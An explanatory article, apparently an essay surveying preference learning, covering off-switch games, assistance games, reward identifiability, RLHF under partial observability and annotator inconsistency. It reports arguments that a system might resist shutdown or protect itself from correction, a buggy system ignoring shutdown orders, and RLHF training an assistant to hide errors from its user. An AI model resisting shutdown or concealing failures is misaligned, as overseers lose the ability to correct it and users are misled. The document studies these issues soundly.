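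Sometimes a robot is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. They also modelled people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and found the same trade-off, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

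The premise that waiting is free also matters. In the booking example asking cost 1, and the assistant stopped asking at 95%.

### What happens once the system is confident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that, instead of waiting, the robot could do better by refusing to be switched off, observing people until it has learned what it can, and then acting on the result. They reject the premise that the human's decision is the only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves called an important limitation. For example, an assistant might learn more from reading ten years of its user's email than from one cancelled booking.

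Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell replied that the system will act cautiously and ask permission while it has more to learn. It can safely keep observing without permission, he said, only if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. He also said the system could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero. If they had merely left out the exact truth and the system settled on something 0.1% worse, he thought people would probably still do far better than on their own.

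Yudkowsky answered that the system would stop deferring once it expected no more useful evidence, even if it was still uncertain, and that it could foresee that point and protect itself beforehand. He also thinks any learning rule people can write today would end up far from what people value, and that the resulting system wouldn't let anyone correct the rule. Astral Codex Ten interprets the dispute as being about whether a system could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected.

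That does seem to be the crux. If the model is right, people lose little when deference ends, since they would rarely have a reason to press the switch. If it is wrong, they need the switch, and the argument no longer gives the system a reason to leave it alone. Uncertainty buys time to correct a system whose prior and choice model are roughly right, but it can't replace getting them right. (There is a further dispute over whether people have a utility function for the system to converge on at all.)

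Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an ordinary programming error can make a system ignore a shutdown order. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. In 10% of cases, a flipped sign in the code makes the system score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and it ignores an order to shut down because no possible evidence about the human's preferences would make shutting down score higher. The result is harmful 5% of the time, which lowers the average value by 2.5, and nothing the human does can make up that loss.

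If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the order works if it can. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small, checked piece of code rather than on a correct prior and reward function.

Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational user, an assistant may not defer if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for. Running old code on the old system is worth 3, and running new code on the new system is worth 5. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, while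 old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1.

If the assistant always waits, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. The user gains but can no longer veto every action. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the user everything it knows. If it can tell the user only part of what it knows, it can end up deferring less often than if it could tell the user nothing.

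*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the first step of the argument because an AI agent might not value learning. Even one that did might not be sure of learning people's actual preferences.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks, where the goal is one of about $10^{400}$ possible houses. The human and the assistant build the house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

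An assistant trained with basic PPO built none of the house, and the best of many variants built 7% of it. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy because it also depended on what the human did. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put a block are wrong, so it learns to do nothing.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search uses both predictions to choose actions that are likely to help. With the same simulated user as in the PPO tests, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the user's actions from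 200 to 158.

Building the simulated user took as much care as building the assistant. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. Models that imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which had finished 91% of the house after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. The assistants that learned alongside the pure reward maximisers performed worst. As in the booking problem, a wrong model of the person produces a worse assistant even when the goal is well defined.

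They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that predicts the user's next action, as code-completion tools do, and with a version of that assistant trained further to imitate an expert human helper. Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and participants weren't told which helper they had.

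| Assistant | Share of house it built | Simulated user's actions | People's rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the user | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. If it built a wall too high and they broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks itself.

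This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before. It is weaker evidence that they work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test RLHF. More than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and it's unclear how an annotator would compare a step left with a step up. The imitating assistant also learned from only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero trained on simulated games in which the program had the blueprint and could score every block.

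### Two theoretical results from 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly a human and an assistant can learn to work together over $T$ rounds. In each round, the human has a preference that only they can see and chooses an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. Even with only 20 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are $10^{30}$ pairs of policies, so trying them all is impractical.

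They give efficient algorithms for both players that earn at least 63% (exactly, $1 - 1/e$) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 16 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round halves. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human's actions encode a policy for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as about $T^{1/2}$, and the same increase in rounds cuts the average to a quarter. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false.

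The assistant's algorithm needs only its list of actions and the reward after each round. The human's algorithm is more demanding because it plans for both players, and real travellers don't book tickets that way. The result also assumes that the assistant's actions don't change the human's preferences, and that the assistant sees the true reward every round. Seeing the true reward would remove much of the difficulty of validating a preference model.

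*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines what one action can reveal. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot gives that only a 20% probability.

The person puts a block at the side. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning assumes they are building alone, and someone building the other shape alone would also start at the side half the time. The probability it gives to the shape the person wants therefore rises only to 33%, however rational it assumes the person to be, and it wrongly puts its block on top. The person can't prevent this, because putting their own block on top would also be wrong.

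The robot does better if it assumes the person chooses actions to make their goal clear. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put a block on top, since that would leave the robot in no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean that both belong at the side, so the robot is certain after one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy whenever each goal has actions that distinguish it from the others and the person loses nothing by taking them. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions available to the person and to the robot.

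The proof assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational and reasons as the robot expects. Suppose someone wants the other shape and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot. The simpler robot would finish the right shape, but the cleverer one would build the wrong shape with complete confidence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control, because it responds more to what they do. But they tested it by calculation on the block example, so it is unclear how often real people send the expected signals.

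### Compared with a fixed reward model

An assistance game rewards an assistant for asking questions, hedging, and adapting to the person it is helping. Laidlaw and colleagues add that it removes the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal. A chatbot trained on approval, by contrast, is rewarded for an answer that only looks good.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A reward model scores a response in one pass, but an assistant that plans under uncertainty has to consider many possible goals, how the person would react under each, and what it would learn from the reaction. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. However, most of this computation may be needed only during training. Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well without search, using only the network's suggested actions.

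Developers don't yet train large language models this way at scale, although Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how they could. Messages would be the actions, written task descriptions would be the goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. Each part is harder to get right than in Minecraft. A blueprint shows whether a block is in the right place, but no list of task descriptions covers everything people want from a trip. A simulated user who explains themselves more clearly than real people do would teach the assistant to ask too few questions. The judge is a learned reward model, fixed before deployment, so an assistant that found its weaknesses could exploit them, just as a chatbot can under RLHF. Programming is probably the best place to start, because hidden tests can stand in for the goal.

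Newer work on language models uses parts of this idea. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes RLHF with a reward model that represents its own uncertainty and selects the responses it would learn most from. The paper estimates that this could eventually need 1,000 times less data than ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset. But the uncertainty is used to guide the collection of training data, not to decide when a deployed assistant should check with its user.

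*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train a coding assistant without guessing the person's goal. The assistant learns to write only text that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the person has a real decision to make. A travel assistant trained this way would fill in the passport number and leave the choice of train to the traveller.

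## What choices cannot reveal about preferences

A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Imagining unlimited data helps to separate the errors that more data would correct from the ones that would remain.

An assistant that has learned to predict a traveller's every booking by watching them could still be wrong about what the traveller wants. Different reward functions can lead to the same bookings. The assistant may also misunderstand how the traveller's preferences lead to bookings, and so mistake a bad habit for a preference. If it learned from ratings, the traveller may have rated journeys without seeing everything that happened.

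### Many reward functions, one set of choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines how precisely several common kinds of data can identify a reward function. It compares reward functions by whether they would produce the same data and whether they would lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. If every pair that produces the same data also leads to the same best policy, the data are enough for choosing a policy, even if they don't identify a single reward function. For example, the assistant doesn't need the exact value of an hour if it will only choose among the coach, the train and the flight from earlier.

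One way to change a reward function without changing the best policy is potential shaping. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which is zero in states where the journey ends. The new reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The traveller gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Suppose there are three states, Home, Madrid and Lisbon. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 100 in Madrid and zero elsewhere.

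| Step or route | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home to Madrid | −40 | −40 + 0.9 × 100 = 50 |
| Madrid to Lisbon | −50 | −50 − 100 = −150 |
| Home to Lisbon, direct | −100 | −100 |
| Whole trip via Madrid | −40 + 0.9 × (−50) = −85 | 50 + 0.9 × (−150) = −85 |
| Whole trip, direct | −100 | −100 |

The shaped reward function describes someone who loves arriving in Madrid and hates leaving it. The original describes someone who finds that route less bad. Both people go via Madrid, and because the routes' total rewards differ by 15 under either function, both would make the same mistakes equally often. No record of their trips from Home to Lisbon can therefore distinguish them. They would answer differently if asked whether they would rather fly to Madrid and stop there or stay at home. The first would go (50 against 0) and the second would stay (−40 against 0).

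The table below lists what unlimited data of each kind would leave open. "Noisy" means that people choose better options more often, following the exponential formula from earlier with a known $\beta$. (None of these data settle the reward for events that can't happen, so the table leaves those out.)

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
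| Noisy demonstrations in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | None |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trips | At least the same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
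| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Multiplying by a positive number and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and single steps in the same order |

People's choices reveal more about their preferences when they sometimes make mistakes. If someone picks the train over the coach 73% of the time, we can infer that the two are 1 point apart, but if they always pick the train, we can infer only that it is better. We can infer the size of the gap only if the mistakes follow exactly the assumed pattern, which Skalse and colleagues think is unlikely in real data. Without the size of the gap, comparisons may not be enough to determine the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the earlier gamble is worth taking for a win of 11 but not for a win of 9.

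Most of these data, though not error-free comparisons, are enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from. So the usual reply to worries about identifiability, that ambiguity matters only if it changes the policy, is right while the environment stays the same. When the environment changes, ambiguity that made no difference before can lead to the wrong policy.

Suppose a tight connection gets the traveller to Lisbon early 90% of the time and strands them 10% of the time. If arriving early is worth 10 and being stranded is worth −90, booking it is worth 0 on average. It is also worth 0 if arriving early is worth −10 and being stranded is worth 90. Nobody could tell these two reward functions apart by watching when the traveller books tight connections. Then a strike raises the chance of being stranded to 50%. If the first reward function is the traveller's, the booking is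 now worth −40, but an assistant that learned the second values it at 40 and books it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data leave this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward for any action whose results have become more or less likely could be anything.

In this case comparisons would help, because the assistant could ask whether the traveller would rather arrive early or be stranded. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity about preferences than either kind alone, provided each rules out something the other doesn't. They add that most kinds of data from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguities, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

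### A taste or a mistake?

All of this assumes that we know how the traveller turns preferences into choices. A traveller who always books late, paying €150 for a ticket that cost €90 a month before, may like to keep their plans open and think that is worth the extra €60. Or they may want the €90 ticket but keep putting off buying it. A good assistant would leave the first kind of traveller alone and remind the second to book early, but it cannot tell them apart from their bookings.

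In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations can settle such cases. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They imagine an observer who already knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer wants to find the pair that produced the policy, and any candidate must satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

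If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, every reward function fits. Whatever the late booker wants, there is a possible planner that ignores it and books late. A planner can also be turned upside down. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If $p$ picks the best action, $-p$ picks the worst. The late booker could therefore love spontaneity and be good at getting it, or hate it and fail to avoid it every time.

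Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity gives no reason to prefer the first story, even though the second sounds absurd and most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A program that writes out the sensible pair needs only two extra minus signs to write out its opposite.

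Some even stranger pairs are among the simplest that fit. In one, the traveller wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. In another, they get a point for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and always take the action worth the most points. A program that writes out $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to write out either pair. No pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$, because running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$.

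They argue that the true pair is probably more complex because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to reproduce that difference. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and for the same person when the order of the questions changes.

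This last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. If real goals and real habits of planning produced the traveller's behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might have to contain them. The true pair would then be about as simple as the strange ones. But that would only produce a tie, and the upside-down pair would still be in it. (The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair is one character long.)

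Changing the environment may not help either. If the late fare rises to €200 and the traveller still books late, they may value open plans at more than €110, or they may still be procrastinating. In the extreme case, where an assistant can't rule out any reward function, its regret under some of them is at least half of the worst possible regret, whatever it does.

With fairly mild assumptions, choices can again reveal a lot about preferences. Assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones is enough to exclude the upside-down planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For example, a friend who hears the late booker curse the fare every month would conclude that the booker procrastinates,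 which assumes that people who curse an outcome didn't want it.

How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on what they assume about the person's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that this person's average regret eventually vanishes, the observer can generally learn which action the person prefers in each state, but not how they rank the others. If the person's mistakes follow the exponential formula, the observer can bound the error in their estimate of the whole reward function. But a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes in exactly that pattern.

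A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell from their route which reward they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist to benefit from this.

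### Judging what you can't see

People who know exactly what they want can still misjudge whether they got it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with an evaluator who sees only part of what an assistant does, forms a belief about the rest, and judges on that basis.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, and if it then fails, the user loses one more point for not being told. The user sees only a log. If only the driver installation appears in the log, the assistant either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the error.

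Suppose the installation works half the time and the user considers the two explanations of a short log equally likely. A short log then looks worth −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF would train the assistant to hide its errors, because a hidden failure looks better (−2) than an admitted one (−4). Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. RLHF stops rewarding it only when the user is more than 83% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

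A more suspicious user causes the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. A user who is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4 and an attempt with full logging at −2.5. RLHF would train the assistant to make the attempt anyway, to show the user that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, any policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

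Developers could try to correct for what the user can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated users whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction led to the best policy in three out of four cases, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the user's answers determine only the average value of the two. A reward function could assign a million points to success with the messages off, lower the value of success with them on to keep the average the same, and still fit every answer. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues suggest including some costly evaluations in which people see everything, or letting people question the assistant about what it did.

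People also miss things in plain view. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the usual Bradley-Terry gap with

$$\ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better A is on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention this particular comparison gets, and $\eta$ is the pull of irrelevant things such as the order of the options. People may split evenly because two options are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. Xing proves that the choices alone can't separate these cases. For any scores and any levels of attention, some set of irrelevant pulls explains the data exactly.

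One of Xing's examples shows how this can make a reward model rank options wrongly. Suppose three tickets are worth 2, 1 and 0 on reflection. The best ticket has generous refund terms that few people read, while anyone can see that the second-best arrives earlier than the worst. Say 60% of people choose the best ticket over each of the others, and 88% choose the second-best over the worst. The majority chooses the better ticket in every pair, but Bradley-Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison put the second-best ticket first because it beats the worst by such a wide margin, and collecting more votes would not correct the error.

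Data other than choices can help narrow down what people prefer. Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose and where they look. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's reward as an average and a spread around it. Developers can't determine both from comparisons alone, but they can if they also know how often each response passes two fixed thresholds.

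### How economists deal with it

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, inferring people's preferences from a series of choices that affect one another. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the standard economic model leads to the same exponential formula for choices. Economists explain the randomness differently, by assuming that people always choose the best option, but for reasons the researcher can only partly see.

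Choice data supply fewer independent numbers than there are unknown rewards. With three states and four actions, there are twelve rewards. The four choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the data supply only nine independent numbers. Economists often fill the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. For example, a study of readers of serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. Economists also usually take the discount factor as known and assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct.

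Sometimes researchers can instead assume what people want and infer what they believe from their choices. A study of professional tennis assumed that servers want to win, which is hard to dispute, and inferred their beliefs about where to serve. It attributed their poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

Rawat and Rust warn that assuming the value of one action is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit people's choices perfectly and still predict badly when circumstances change. In their extreme case, the researcher sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. Suppose a traveller buys a €40 railcard 90% of the time when the old one expires, because it halves their fares for a year. The reward is then ln 0.9, or −0.11, for buying the card and ln 0.1, or −2.30, for not buying it. This fits the traveller's behaviour exactly,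 but it treats the card as something they enjoy buying. If the railway abolishes the discount, the model still predicts that they will buy the card 90% of the time.

The logarithm is a form of potential shaping, which is supposed to be harmless. In the formula used by Skalse and colleagues, the shaping bonus depends on the state the traveller reaches, so someone who buys a useless card gets no bonus for cheap fares. A reward that depends only on the current state and action must instead include the expected bonus, calculated from the original probabilities of what happens next, so the bonus is wrong when those probabilities change.

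A reward function can be useful without being identifiable, as long as conditions stay much the same. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. To predict behaviour under new conditions, economists prefer to observe people in more than one environment. If someone's choices follow the exponential formula, observing them in two environments that work differently enough determines their reward function up to a constant. For example, observing the traveller before and after the railway abolishes the discount would show whether they like railcards or cheap fares.

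An assistant's developers can test a preference model in the same way. The usual test is to predict choices the model wasn't trained on, but a wrong model can still score perfectly if those choices are of the same kind as the training data. A more informative test is to change something and see whether the model predicts how people respond. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which economists fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then correctly predicted how the treated group would behave.

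The developers could offer the late booker the €90 ticket a month ahead, with free cancellation until the day of travel. Someone who values flexibility should take it, since it keeps their plans open and saves €60. If the late booker still pays €150 at the last minute, procrastination is the better explanation. Even then, the developers are assuming that a traveller who wanted both flexibility and a low price would accept an offer of both.

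## Whether annotators' answers measure preferences

Annotators have to answer even when they have no preference. Lambert notes that some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. An annotator who can't tell two responses apart must still favour one, and the reward model learns from that answer just as it would from a firm preference.

Social scientists say a measurement has construct validity when it measures what its users think it measures. If annotators' answers lack construct validity, a reward model can predict those answers perfectly and still be a poor guide to what the annotators want.

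### Answers without opinions

Political scientists encountered this problem when they interviewed the same people more than once. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many people with no opinion on an issue still give an answer, chosen more or less at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that when interviews were six months apart, typically 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, while about 30% would have done so by chance. If some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses, a 50% rate of repeated answers means that only about 29% have a fixed opinion (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50).

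People can also contradict themselves when they are asked in a different way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize. A pair might be an 80% chance of €5 and a 10% chance of €40. People who chose the bet they were likelier to win often bid more for the other one when they later priced each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that bidders start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, while choosers have no such starting point. Similarly, an annotator might choose the train over the coach but give the coach more marks out of 100.

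Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They also draw on Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the information is the same.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built from 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants rated each reply with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Each row below gives one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

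| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever seems important at the time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
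| Measurement artefact | Inattention, confusion or a faulty task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent any disagreement |

Answers that reflect genuine preferences should stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded, and should predict what people later do. But annotators can answer consistently and still interpret the question differently from what the developers meant. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on.

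### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests, mostly borderline ones, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, as they were in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (36%).

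The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. All 673 pairs of ratings come from just seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. In about 106 cases people correctly rated that request more than 15 points higher, yet these cases count towards the 240. The three pairs the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. For these, 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

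The PRISM figure is also uncertain, because an appendix reports a larger set of 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, with 55% of them inconsistent. The larger set may include different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. The paper's statement that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs fits this set better than the smaller one.

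In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the language model were exactly the same. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This pattern largely follows from how the researchers assigned the categories, though they take it as support for them.

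### Does inconsistency change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to find out how inconsistency affects a dataset's conclusions. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. The half of the annotators with lower ratios, whom they considered more consistent, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did.

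The paper also simulates a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five annotators per request and taking a majority vote on whether the request's harm score was above 50. Its main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points.

The appendix supports smaller effects. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13-point difference is between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. With groups of five, some labels would also flip by chance, and the researchers don't report how many would flip between random halves.

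More seriously, the ratio may not measure inconsistency at all. PluriHarms deliberately contains mild and severe requests on the same theme. An annotator who rates every self-harm request 95 has no variance within that theme, while one who rates the mild requests 20 and the severe ones 90 has a lot, but may be reading more carefully. If strict annotators react to the theme and lenient ones to the details, strict annotators would look more consistent even if everyone's preferences were equally stable.

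### No preference, or a weak one?

Suppose annotators answer the same A-or-B question twice, and 62.5% give the same answer both times. A quarter of them may have a fixed opinion while the rest answer at random (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). Or they may all have a weak preference, and choose the option they prefer 75% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Two answers per person can't distinguish these explanations, but ten could, because about 25% of people would give the same answer all ten times under the first explanation and about 6% under the second.

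Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a person has no preference. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold a mix of considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. If he is right, many changeable answers reflect weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They worry that the data also contain answers with no preference behind them, and answers that depend on the wording or order of the options.

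A person's scores can also vary while their ranking of the replies stays the same. PRISM participants saw up to four replies to their opening message, so the same greeting might score 100 beside three bad replies and 50 beside better ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than ranking and adds noise to each person's answers. RLHF usually trains on rankings, so inconsistent scores from one person needn't make the reward model worse.

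PluriHarms also contains evidence of stable individual differences. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. This improvement couldn't happen if people answered at random, although part of it may come from learning that some people give higher scores to everything.

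Answers from annotators with no preference harm training much more if they lean in one direction than if they are random. Random answers only pull the result towards 50%, so with enough data the other annotators' preferences still show. But suppose 30% of annotators have a preference, and 60% of them choose the train. The other 70% have no preference, and 60% of them choose the coach because its description is longer. The train then gets 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of the votes, and the reward model learns to favour the coach.

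One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a richer noise model could account for such effects, for example by including a term for length. They agree that such models are available, but say that an answer with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative only under one wording. They also argue that the inconsistency isn't just carelessness, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it, so developers can't avoid it by screening out certain kinds of people.

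A developer might also object that current pipelines work well enough, or that preference data will matter less as more training uses rewards that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and they haven't shown that filtering improves a reward model. They also acknowledge that only one researcher judged which PluriHarms requests were equivalent, and that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall because they classified only inconsistent ratings. Still, they estimate that the basic check, repeating 5% of the items, adds only $250 to a $5,000 project.

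### When people really disagree

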